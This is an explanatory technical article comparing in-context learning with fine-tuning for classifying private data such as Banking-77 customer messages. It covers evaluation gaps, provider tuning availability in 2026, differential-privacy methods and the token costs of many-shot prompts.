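# In-Context Learning as a Substitute for Fine-Tuning Closed Models on Private Data

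## In-context learning, fine-tuning and how to compare them

In-context learning gets a language model to do a task by placing worked examples in the text it receives. The model itself does not change. Fine-tuning is the older method, in which a developer trains an existing model further on labelled examples, which changes the numbers inside it.

Many organisations would like to fine-tune a model but cannot. For example, a bank may have ten thousand customer messages that its staff have sorted by topic, and may want to sort the next million with a model whose owner does not let customers train it on such data. The bank can still include sorted messages as examples in its prompts. It is hard to say how much less accurate this is than fine-tuning, partly because researchers measure the difference in several ways, which can even rank the two methods differently.

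### What a language model computes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by assigning a probability to each possible next word. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write a longer answer, the model picks one token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

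The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training. Training goes through enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights step by step to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The weights stay fixed after training, but a user can still vary the prompt, the text sent to the model. The context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in and produce in one call, limits the prompt's length. It is 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 and 128,000 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

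Qwen2.5-7B is an open model, meaning anyone can download its weights, run them and train them further. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model as a service, where customers send prompts and get text back.

### A bank's messages

Supervised classification assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, called the label space, using examples already labeled with their correct class. The running example here comes from Banking-77, a public dataset introduced in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020). It contains 13,083 customer service messages to a bank, each labeled with one of 77 intents, which describe what the customer wants. For example, the message "I am still waiting on my card?" has the intent card_arrival (Hugging Face, *Dataset Card for BANKING77*).

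That is harder than it looks because the next intent on the list is card_delivery_estimate, and a careful person who had never seen the bank's scheme could not say with confidence where card_arrival ends and card_delivery_estimate begins. Casanueva and colleagues built the dataset with such overlaps in it. For example, a top-up that failed and a top-up that went through and was then reversed are separate intents. Single words can also mislead. A customer who writes "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" wants to link an existing card, so the intent for lost cards is wrong. Private label schemes tend to have the same problems, because their boundaries are internal conventions that nobody outside the organization has read. Labelled examples are often the only written record of these conventions.

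### Classifying with examples in the prompt

A labelled example in a prompt is a demonstration. Here the message about the missing card serves as the first of three demonstrations, and a new message follows with its intent left blank:

```
message: I am still waiting on my card?
intent: card_arrival

message: Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through?
intent: top_up_failed

message: Could you assist me in finding my lost card?
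intent: lost_or_stolen_card

message: When did you send me my new card?
intent:
```

The model does what it always does and continues the text. After three repetitions of the pattern, the likeliest continuation is the name of an intent, and with luck it is card_arrival. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give the procedure a general form. Write the k demonstrations as pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_k, y_k), the new message as x, and the label space as Y. The prediction is then

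ŷ = arg max_{y ∈ Y} P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x)

The prediction is the label, out of 77, to which the model gives the highest probability after reading all the demonstrations and the new message. The model's weights do not change. If the prompt also contains an instruction, it goes to the right of the bar in P with the demonstrations and the message.

A label such as card_arrival usually takes several tokens. Its probability is the product of the token probabilities, each at most 1, which puts long names at a disadvantage. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) therefore compared candidate answers by likelihood per token on most multiple-choice tasks in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

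The formula is somewhat idealised for a closed model, because it assumes that one can read the probability of all 77 labels, or at least stop the model from writing anything else. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025) did the latter on open models by raising the score of every token that could lead to a valid label, but they note that users generally cannot do this through a provider's service. The customer of a closed model gets a written answer and has to check it against the list. An answer such as "card_delay", which is not one of this bank's intents, counts as an error. Current prompts reduce the problem by listing the valid labels. For a version of the banking task in Wolof, French and English, *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses an instruction that names all the intents and asks the model to explain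 its reasoning before it gives the exact label.

That prompt is zero-shot because it contains no demonstrations. Few-shot prompts contain up to a few dozen, and many-shot prompts contain hundreds or thousands. GPT-3 made few-shot prompting widely known, although Brown and colleagues trace the idea to GPT-2, a year earlier, and call its results far inferior to fine-tuning. They typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in its context window. They found it sometimes competitive with the best fine-tuned systems of the day and often well behind them.

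Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations in its prompt or merely recognises one it met in training. Jurafsky and Martin lean towards the view that demonstrations mostly convey what the task is and what form the answer should take, and that even demonstrations with wrong labels can improve results. This is plausible for judging whether a film review is positive, which any large model can already do. It is harder to believe as a full account of Banking-77, where the bank itself decides the line between two similar intents and the model needs information about where that line falls.

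### Fine-tuning on the same message

For fine-tuning, the same message becomes a training pair: x is the text "I am still waiting on my card?" and y is 11, the number that stands for card_arrival in the dataset. With n such pairs, training looks for weights θ that make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

If the model gives card_arrival a probability of 0.2 for this message, the pair adds −log 0.2, about 1.6, to the sum. If further training raises the probability to 0.9, the pair adds about 0.1. The training program computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over many passes through the data.

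The formulas for in-context classification and fine-tuning differ in where the examples appear. In-context classification puts them in the prompt, to the right of the bar, so the model has to process them, or reuse stored processing of them, each time it classifies a message. Fine-tuning uses them to change θ. The fine-tuned model then needs only the new message as input, and the context window doesn't limit how many examples it can be trained on.

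Full fine-tuning, one of the ways to adapt a model, updates all its weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) point out in *LoRA* that this produces a second model as large as the first, so a company that fine-tuned GPT-3 for a hundred tasks would have to store a hundred models of that size.

LoRA, Hu and colleagues' alternative to full fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. A model keeps most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and training changes only B and A. In GPT-3, such a matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million numbers. At a rank of 4, meaning B has 4 columns and A has 4 rows, B and A together have 98,304. B starts out as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning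 on the models they tried, including GPT-3. That result may not hold for other tasks, so a comparison that uses LoRA to represent fine-tuning may come out differently from one that trains every weight.

The last step of the model ordinarily scores each token in the vocabulary. A classification head instead scores each of the 77 intents, so the tuned model cannot return an invalid label. Developers can train the head with the rest of the model or keep the other weights frozen. Bertsch and colleagues set the head's starting values from the model's own scores for the first token of each label name, which helps a good deal with few examples but hardly at all with many.

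### Scoring a classifier

Accuracy is the share of test messages that the classifier labels correctly. It estimates how often the classifier would be right on messages with the same mix of classes as the test set, so rare classes have little effect on it. If 90 of 100 test messages are about card arrival and 10 are about cards swallowed by a cash machine, a program that always answers "card_arrival" has an accuracy of 90%.

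That program gets a low score on macro-F1. For each class, precision (P) is the share of the classifier's answers of that class that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the class's true members that the classifier finds. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the classes, with each class weighted equally whatever its size. For card arrival, precision is 0.9 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.95. For swallowed cards, F1 is 0, so macro-F1 is about 0.47.

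Two formulas are called macro-F1, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. One averages the per-class F1 scores. The other, described by Opitz (2024) in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, averages precision and recall over the classes and then combines the two averages; the results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, recommend the first because the second can give too high a score to a classifier that heavily favours some classes. Bertsch and colleagues computed both accuracy and macro-F1 on Banking-77 and four similar datasets, saw very similar trends and reported accuracy.

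Small differences in either score may not be meaningful. Bertsch and colleagues test on 250 messages per dataset, which gives a standard error of about two points at an accuracy of 88%. On Banking-77's full test set of 3,080 messages, it would be about 0.6. Other researchers have also criticised some of Banking-77's labels as doubtful, so a classifier near the top of the scale may lose points for correct answers.

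### Two gaps

The same-model gap is the accuracy of a fine-tuned model minus the accuracy of the same base model given demonstrations in its prompt. The cross-model gap is the accuracy of a fine-tuned open model minus the accuracy of a closed model used with prompting alone. A positive gap means the fine-tuned model is more accurate.

An invented example shows how much the same-model gap and the cross-model gap can differ. Suppose a closed model reaches 92% with demonstrations and would reach 95% if its provider allowed fine-tuning, while a smaller open model reaches 82% with demonstrations and 90% after fine-tuning. The closed model's same-model gap is 3 points, which is what the bank loses because it cannot tune the model it has chosen. The cross-model gap is −2 points, so the bank would lose another 2 points by switching to the fine-tuned open model. Even a large same-model gap is not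 enough reason to change models. Switching helps only if the open model's gain from tuning, 8 points here, exceeds the closed model's head start, which is 10.

The bank cannot observe the 95%, because nobody outside the provider can fine-tune such a model. Researchers therefore measure same-model gaps on open models, and readers apply the results to closed ones. In the invented case, the open model's gap is 8 points, so applying it to the closed model would overstate that model's loss by 5 points. The definition doesn't guarantee that a gap measured on one model holds for another, and whether stronger models generally have smaller gaps is an empirical question.

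Even on open models, comparisons of in-context learning and fine-tuning may not use exactly the same model. Bertsch and colleagues fine-tune Llama-2-7B, which has a 4,096-token window. For longer prompts, they mostly use variants that other developers had trained further to accept more text, so the model they prompt is not quite the one they fine-tune. They also keep the version of the tuned model that scores best on the test set itself. They acknowledge that this favours fine-tuning and treat its score as an upper bound.

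The cross-model gap is easier to measure, but subtracting scores from different tests can misstate it. *RuleChef* (2026), a paper on turning a model's knowledge of a task into rules that people can edit, reports over 98% accuracy for a prompted model on 200 Banking-77 messages spanning 25 intents. For context, it also mentions 86–87% for tuned models on all 77 intents with ten examples of each. The difference of more than ten points is not a fair measure of prompting's lead, because the prompted model was tested on only about a third of the intents, a task the paper itself calls relatively simple.

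### Equal data and all the data

Either gap also depends on how many labelled examples each method gets. In an equal-data comparison, both methods get k examples, used as demonstrations in the prompt or as training pairs for fine-tuning. In an all-data comparison, the prompt holds as many demonstrations as fit in the context window, and fine-tuning uses the entire labelled set.

Whether prompting or fine-tuning is more accurate can depend on how much data is used for fine-tuning. Casanueva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on Banking-77. It reached 83.4% accuracy with 10 examples per intent (770 in all), 90.0% with 30 per intent, and 93.7% with the whole training set of about 10,000. A hypothetical closed model that reached 88% with 770 demonstrations in its prompt would lead BERT by 4.6 points at equal data, but trail it by 5.7 points if BERT were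 fine-tuned on the whole training set.

Equal-data results show which method gets more out of the same examples, so they matter to an organisation that has few labels or has to pay for each new one. An organisation that already has ten thousand labelled messages should care about the all-data result, since it has no reason to leave nine thousand of them unused. It is not always clear which kind of comparison a published result is, and a chart plotted against "number of examples" can contain both.

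Retrieving demonstrations blurs the line further. For each new message, a search program picks the most similar labelled examples and puts only those in the prompt. The prompt may hold 50 demonstrations, but someone had to label the full set the program chose them from. Bertsch and colleagues point this out about their own charts, which plot retrieval by the number of examples in the prompt. Labels used to choose settings should be counted too. Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of demonstrations on separate labelled data before settling on one, and fine-tuning usually needs such data to pick a learning rate or a stopping point.

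## Why some closed models cannot be tuned on private data

A bank that wants to fine-tune a closed model on its sorted messages may face three obstacles. The provider may not offer tuning for the model the bank wants. It may offer tuning only for models older or smaller than its best ones. Or a law, a regulator or the bank's own policy may forbid sending customers' messages to an outside company.

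Demonstrations get around a missing or outdated tuning service, because anyone who can send a prompt to a model can put labelled messages in it from the day the provider releases the model. They do not get around a ban on sending data out, because they are customers' messages too. If the bank sorts a million messages with the same 500 demonstrations in each prompt, it sends those 500 messages to the provider a million times. Tuning through the provider would send them once. OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* lists this among the advantages of tuning on sensitive data. A strict ban still rules out the provider's tuning service as well as prompting, because tuning requires that one upload.

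### Who could tune what in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never run a tuning job, and on 2 July those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with every model that customers have tuned from them. A GPT-4.1 model tuned just before the 6 January deadline would therefore be usable for little more than a week.

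The service had fallen behind OpenAI's own models well before that. In August 2024, when OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) appeared, customers could tune the company's main model of the day. By 2026 the models open to supervised tuning on text were GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, all from April 2025, while OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 for new work. The replacement that OpenAI suggests for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models is GPT-6 Luna, which customers cannot tune. A firm whose classifier is a tuned GPT-4.1 mini therefore ends up, by default, with a newer model and a prompt. (These dates are for OpenAI's own platform. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its cloud and sets its own schedule.)

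In an email to developers quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it therefore saw fewer uses that require tuning. The quoted passage gives no figures on how accurately a prompted model applies a customer's own labels. Better instruction-following should prevent answers like "card_delay", which is not on the bank's list. It helps less with choosing between card_arrival and card_delivery_estimate, unless someone has written down how they differ.

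Sawers also quotes Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy. Abdullin concedes that tuning works but argues that it takes too much time and money, and carries too much risk, compared with better prompts and quality checks. Tessl, which published Sawers's article, has a commercial interest in that view because it sells tools for managing context for coding agents.

According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, the company's own service does not currently offer fine-tuning, and interested customers should ask their Anthropic contact, which leaves room for private arrangements. Fine-tuning was publicly available through Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that sells access to many companies' models. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), customers could tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, in one region,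 Oregon.

AWS customers can no longer tune Claude 3 Haiku. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, they cannot start new tuning jobs on a model once AWS has moved it to the "Legacy" stage. Claude 3 Haiku reached that stage in Oregon on 10 March 2026, sixteen months after tuning opened, and its end of life there on 10 September. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 20 April as the date of the model's retirement from Anthropic's own service. A few other regions kept the model longer, without tuning, but AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* lists end-of-life dates of 13 and 27 November for the last of them.

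No newer Claude seems to have replaced Claude 3 Haiku as a tunable model. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed it as the only tunable Claude, four months after AWS stopped taking new tuning jobs for it. Such lists can mislead, and in May, Sawers also counted Claude on Bedrock among the remaining places to tune a closed model. Bedrock customers can prompt much newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which appear in AWS's *Models at a glance*. On the public evidence, though, a customer without a private arrangement could not tune any Claude in December 2026.

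The rest of AWS's July list has shrunk too. It included seven of Meta's Llama models, which are open and can be tuned elsewhere. On 7 July AWS withdrew four of them in Oregon, the region where it offered tuning, and on 30 September it moved the other three to the Legacy stage. Of the text models on the list, customers could still start new tuning jobs only on Amazon's own Nova models (Nova 2 Lite, Lite, Micro and Pro). These models are closed, but Amazon's policy does not stop a bank that is content with Nova from tuning them.

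Google also still lets customers tune closed models, and Google Cloud recommends supervised tuning for classification, starting from about 100 labelled examples. The clearest example is Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a second method for that model, reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the customer's scoring function rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. Customers can use this method on top of supervised tuning.

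StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a news aggregator's summary from June, lists the 2.5 Pro and Flash models, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash as open to supervised tuning. Google Cloud had scheduled the 2.5 models to retire on 16 October 2026. A developer who posted an *Allowlist request* on a Google forum in June could see only the 2.5 models as tunable, and understood that Google was granting access to 3.1 Flash-Lite case by case. That leaves 3.5 Flash as the only Gemini model that ordinary customers could count on tuning this way in December. By then Google was also selling newer models, such as Gemini 4 Neon, which appears in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November.

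Google charges 1.5 times the ordinary price to run tuned versions of Gemini 3 and later models. Google Cloud has also advised customers to turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning after supervised tuning, or set it to the minimum, because the training examples contain answers without reasoning. A comparison of tuned and prompted versions of the same Gemini model may therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of reasoning, since the tuned version may answer at once while the prompted one reasons first.

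Another weakness of tuning at a provider is that a tuned model lasts only as long as its base model. In the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, from April 2026, a developer was running a live service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, expected Google to shut the model down in June, and had no newer Gemini to tune in its place. The later retirement date gave this developer four more months. With in-context learning, the bank can give the next model the same labelled messages as demonstrations, and only has to check that they still work.

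### What the provider and the customer can see

None of this helps an organisation whose data must stay in-house. Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* and concluded that such an organisation should use an open model.

Using a closed model with private data involves three parties: the provider that hosts the model, the organisation that owns the labelled data, and whoever sends in new inputs and reads the answers. Private information can escape at three points. The provider sees the labelled data that the organisation puts in its prompts, and it also sees every new input. The person who reads the answers may learn something about the labelled data, because a model can repeat parts of its prompt or answer differently when the prompt contains a particular example.

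How much that last leak matters depends on who gets the answers. If the bank runs a public chatbot with real customer messages in its prompt, a stranger can try to extract them. If the bank only uses the model to sort incoming messages and rejects any answer outside its 77 intents, each answer carries at most log₂ 77, or about 6.3, bits of information, and it goes to the bank's own software. The provider is then the main concern. The new messages also contain far more private text than the demonstrations, since there are a million of them and only 500 demonstrations in the example above.

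Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what answers can reveal about the data behind them. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by a single example, such as one customer's message. A procedure A that involves some randomness satisfies the limit if, for every set R of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ

ε limits how much one example can change the probability of any output, and δ is a small allowance for that limit to fail. At ε = 0.3, apart from that allowance, an output can be at most 1.35 times as likely with the customer's message as without it, so someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether the message was there. Hanke and colleagues follow common practice and mostly use ε = 8, with δ equal to one divided by the number of training examples. At ε = 8 the factor is about 3,000, which is a weak guarantee in the worst case, though real leakage may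 be much smaller than the limit allows. The limit also applies to only one example at a time, so an ε of 8 is effectively 24 for a customer who wrote three of the messages.

### Private demonstrations and private tuning

Hanke and colleagues compare four ways of giving a closed model private demonstrations under differential privacy. In one of them, DP-ICL, the bank would split its labelled messages into about 100 groups and make a prompt from each. It would run each new message through all the prompts, count the votes for each label, add random noise to the counts and choose the label with the highest noisy count. Each customer's message is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote, and the noise hides a change of that size. But the bank pays for about 100 calls per message, and each answer uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, so it can classify only a limited number of messages.

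PromptPATE uses the vote only at the start. About 200 prompts vote on labels for public texts, and the bank then builds one prompt from the best of those examples. The bank can reuse that prompt without limit, but it needs suitable public texts to build it. With DP-FewShotGen, the bank has the model write new examples for each label one token at a time, adding noise at each step to mask the influence of any real example. With DP-OPT, the bank uses an open model on its own machines to write a private prompt, including the instructions, and sends only the finished prompt to the closed model.

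DP-ICL, PromptPATE and the basic form of DP-FewShotGen add noise only after the provider's model has read the original messages. Their guarantee therefore protects against people who read the answers or the finished prompt, but not against the provider. DP-OPT, and a version of DP-FewShotGen that uses a local open model, keep the original messages inside the bank. None of the four methods hides the new messages that the bank wants to classify.

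DP-OPT's need for a local model is also its weak point. Hanke and colleagues point out that an organisation able to run a capable open model on its own machines could tune that model directly, without involving the provider. They test this with PrivateLoRA, which is LoRA training with differential privacy. Each training step caps how far any one example can move the weights, then adds random noise.

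They measure accuracy on four public classification tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST2), judging sentiment in a second dataset (Mpqa), detecting whether a text concerns a disaster (Disaster), and sorting questions into six types (Trec). Selected results follow. The cost column is their estimate for preparing the classifier and answering 10,000 queries on SST2.

| Method | Model | Trec accuracy (%) | Average of four tasks (%) | Cost (US$) |
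|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | GPT-3 Davinci (closed) | 51.8 | 76.3 | 6.00 |
| Demonstrations, no privacy guarantee | GPT-3 Davinci (closed) | 79.1 | 82.9 | 6.00 |
| DP-OPT | GPT-3 Davinci (closed) | 68.7 | 81.4 | 8.10 |
| DP-ICL | GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | 16.2 | 68.2 | 138.00 |
| PromptPATE | Claude 2.1 (closed) | 79.3 | 84.5 | 53.60 |
| PrivateLoRA | RoBERTa Large (open) | 93.9 | 89.3 | 3.85 |
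| PrivateLoRA | Vicuna 7B (open) | 97.3 | 90.3 | 14.58 |

Privately tuned RoBERTa Large beats GPT-3 Davinci by about 8 points on average when DP-OPT supplies GPT-3's prompt, even though RoBERTa has 355 million weights, about a five-hundredth of the number usually given for GPT-3 Davinci. Most of this gap is not due to privacy, since GPT-3 Davinci trails by 6.4 points even with ordinary demonstrations and no privacy guarantee. Adding privacy lowers its score by another 1.5 points.

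The table overstates tuning's advantage in some respects. GPT-4 Turbo scores no better on Trec than guessing among the six types. Hanke and colleagues attribute this to the service, which returned only the 20 most likely tokens for each answer, so the right label might be missing. Much of Claude 2.1's shortfall comes from Trec too. On the other three tasks it averages 86.3% against Vicuna's 88.0%, and it leads on both sentiment tasks. Its prompts also used a much stricter privacy setting (ε below 0.3) than Vicuna's training (ε = 8), but a looser setting barely improves PromptPATE, because its final prompt has only a few examples whatever the privacy budget.

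In the terms used earlier, these are cross-model gaps on all the data. PrivateLoRA trained on the full sets, from 4,400 examples for Disaster to 67,300 for SST2, while the prompts held a few examples each. Many-shot prompting under the same privacy rules might narrow the gaps. The closed models date from 2024 or earlier, and the 2026 models are far stronger, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how current closed models would perform. The finding about who sees which data does not depend on model strength.

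The cost figures need the same care. DP-ICL is expensive because it makes 100 calls for each answer, and the gap widens for longer outputs. Summarising 10,000 dialogues with it on GPT-4 Turbo would cost about $3,400, against less than $4 for PrivateLoRA on BART-Large, another small open model. An organisation that used ordinary demonstrations would not need the 100 calls. For the open models, Hanke and colleagues convert running time into the price of rented cloud hardware, which leaves out the staff who look after the system and the hours when a rented machine sits idle. Renting also means sending the organisation's messages to a cloud company, so the claim that the open route reveals nothing to outsiders holds only if the organisation owns the machines.

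### What a contract adds

Many organisations already keep customer records on rented servers and rely on contracts to control what the cloud company does with them. For these organisations, the question is whether a model provider can offer equally good terms.

Providers promise to protect the data that customers use for tuning. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o tuning in 2024, it promised never to share customers' data or use it to train other models. AWS told customers that it would tune a separate copy of Claude 3 Haiku that only they could access. Google Cloud's documentation for *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists the same security controls for prompting, tuning and stored prompts, including data residency, which keeps the data in a chosen region, and encryption with keys that the customer manages. By that measure, a bank loses no protection at Google by prompting with demonstrations instead of tuning.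 Some providers also agree to zero retention, which means they do not keep prompts and answers after processing them.

A contract covers everything the bank sends, including the new messages that differential privacy leaves exposed, but it depends on the provider keeping its promise. The provider's computers still hold readable text while the model runs, and a careless employee, an intruder or a court order can expose it. Zero retention shortens the time in which that can happen. If the bank discovers a breach of contract, it can sue, but it cannot take back the messages.

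Differential privacy provably limits what a procedure's output reveals about any one labelled example, whatever the reader of that output knows or intends. It does not protect the original examples from a provider that receives them as input. Running models on encrypted queries would hide the examples from the provider, but in 2024 Hanke and colleagues judged the technique to be in its infancy for models of this size.

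The two protections therefore suit different leaks. A bank that sorts its own mail mainly needs a contract, since no outsider sees the answers. A bank that offers customers a chatbot with other customers' messages in its prompt needs either differential privacy or demonstrations that contain no real customer's words, because zero retention does not stop the chatbot from revealing those messages. Staff could write such demonstrations by hand, one for each boundary that the model tends to get wrong. Invented messages would also prevent the first of the provider leaks, though the provider would still receive the new messages.

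Hanke and colleagues call open models "strictly preferable" for private data. This is right for an organisation that must keep its data from the provider, because the provider of a closed model receives the text under any contract. But the claim is too strong for an organisation that can lawfully send its data under contract. It can sort its own mail with ordinary demonstrations on the strongest closed model it can buy, and doesn't need DP-ICL or PromptPATE. Whether it should use a closed model depends on accuracy and price.

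An organisation under a strict ban can still use in-context learning on an open model that it runs itself. But because it has the weights, it can also train the model, and tests on Vicuna 7B suggest that training works better. The model averaged 75.3% over the four tasks with a prompt generated by DP-OPT, and 90.3% after PrivateLoRA at the same privacy setting.

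## How many labelled examples fit in a prompt, and what they cost

Each prompt in Hanke and colleagues' tests held a few labelled examples. Current closed models accept thousands, because the largest context windows have grown several hundredfold since GPT-3. For short texts such as customer messages, cost now limits how many examples an organisation can send with every query before the context window does.

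### Counting demonstrations

A context window has to hold the instructions, the demonstrations, the message to classify and the model's answer. The number of demonstrations that fit is therefore

n = (W − I − q − r) / t

where W is the context window, I the length of the instructions, q the length of the new message (the query), r the room kept free for the answer, and t the average length of a demonstration, all in tokens.

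Bertsch and colleagues measured t for the five public classification datasets in their study, counting the input, the label and the formatting around them. TREC is the question-sorting task from Hanke and colleagues' tests, and TREC-fine sorts the same questions into narrower types. NLU consists of requests to a household assistant, and Clinic-150 covers requests on many subjects, from pensions to meals. The last column is the average length multiplied by the number of training examples.

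| Dataset | Classes | Tokens per demonstration | Training examples | Whole training set (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 22.7 | 5,452 | 124,000 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 23.7 | 5,452 | 129,000 |
| NLU | 68 | 20.7 | 19,286 | 399,000 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 27.4 | 10,003 | 274,000 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 22.3 | 15,250 | 340,000 |

The averages leave out the longest 1% of demonstrations, so they are a little low for a bank that sometimes receives page-long complaints.

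If the instructions, query and answer are short enough to ignore, a window of 4,096 tokens holds about 150 Banking-77 demonstrations, fewer than two per intent. A window of 32,768 tokens holds about 1,200, or 15 per intent, and one of 128,000 tokens holds about 4,700, or 60 per intent. A million tokens would hold about 36,000, more than three times the number in the training set.

The number of demonstrations that fit per class depends heavily on the number of classes. All of TREC just fits into 128,000 tokens, which gives each of its six classes about 900 demonstrations on average. Clinic-150's demonstrations are almost the same length, but the same window holds only about 38 for each of its 151 classes.

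Instructions can also take up a lot of room. If the bank's staff write a 50-token definition of every intent, the prompt grows by 3,850 tokens, which would nearly fill a 4,096-token window. In a larger window, the definitions displace only about 140 demonstrations. That is probably a good trade, since a definition can clarify a boundary between intents that several examples leave unclear.

Doubling the length of each example halves the number that fit. If the bank sorts loan files of 2,000 tokens each, a million-token window holds 500 of them and a 128,000-token window holds 64, which is too few for one example of each class in a 77-class scheme.

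Demonstrations that include written reasoning are also long. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested demonstrations that contain reasoning steps (a "chain of thought", or CoT) as well as the answer. One of their geometry demonstrations can be about 30 times as long as a Banking-77 example, or roughly 800 tokens. They could fit a few hundred demonstrations at most in prompts of up to 131,000 tokens, and they concentrated on 128 or fewer. Classifying bank messages needs much shorter reasoning. A sentence on why a message belongs under card_arrival and not card_delivery_estimate might add 30 tokens, which would roughly halve the number of examples that fit.

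All these counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which differs between model families. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives an average of about four characters per token. At that rate, the demonstration about the missing card takes about 15 tokens, but a tokenizer that breaks "card_arrival" into many pieces would need more. Languages that are rare in a tokenizer's training text, such as Wolof, usually need more tokens than English for the same message. Google lets customers count a prompt's tokens before they send it, which is safer than estimating. If the bank's own tokenizer produced 20% more tokens than Bertsch and colleagues found, the Banking-77 training set would take 329,000.

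### From 2,048 tokens to a million

In 2020, GPT-3's 2,048-token window would have held about 75 Banking-77 demonstrations, fewer than one per intent. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, from late 2023, accepted up to 32,000 tokens. Its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 2,000,000 tokens, according to Price Per Token's *Google API Pricing (Updated 2025)* (2025), which would hold about 73,000 demonstrations.

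Several later closed models have smaller windows. Gemini 2.5 Pro went back to 1,048,576 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had 400,000, according to LLM Stats' *GPT-5.2*. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 tokens for the company's two newest models, the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which it presented in November 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

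Demonstrations cannot fill that whole window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000. The difference, 128,000 tokens, is also the model's maximum output. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, reports the same limit for the newer model. In the formula, r is therefore 128,000 even when the answer is a five-token label, which leaves the bank room for about 4,700 fewer demonstrations. About 33,600 still fit, enough to include the Banking-77 training set three times.

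A tuning service accepts far more data than a prompt can hold. For its Gemini 2.5 models, Google Cloud accepted up to 10 million text examples of up to 131,072 tokens each, in a file of at most one gigabyte. The file size is the tighter limit, because 10 million examples would have 100 bytes each, and a Banking-77 demonstration takes about 110 bytes (at four characters per token) before the formatting the file needs.

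This extra capacity seldom matters for short messages. A bank with 10,000 labelled messages can put all of them in a prompt. If it has 10,000 labelled loan files of 2,000 tokens each, the prompt holds 461, less than 5%. The tuning file would have room for all of them and more than 100,000 others.

### What one query costs

Providers charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output. By default, the bank would pay for all its demonstrations again with every message it sorts. Prompt caching reduces that cost. The provider stores the model's processing of the start of a prompt, and later calls that begin with exactly the same text reuse it at a lower price. The demonstrations therefore have to come first, in a fixed order, with the new message after them.

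The cost of a query is

cost = c · p_cached + u · p_in + a · p_out

where c is the number of cached tokens, u the number of new input tokens and a the number of output tokens, each multiplied by its price.

Cached input has become much cheaper relative to uncached input. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists cached input at half the full price for GPT-4o, a quarter for GPT-4.1, a tenth for GPT-5.2 and a twentieth for GPT-6.2 Astra ($0.40 per million tokens, compared with $8.00). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists it at a fortieth ($0.20, compared with $8.00).

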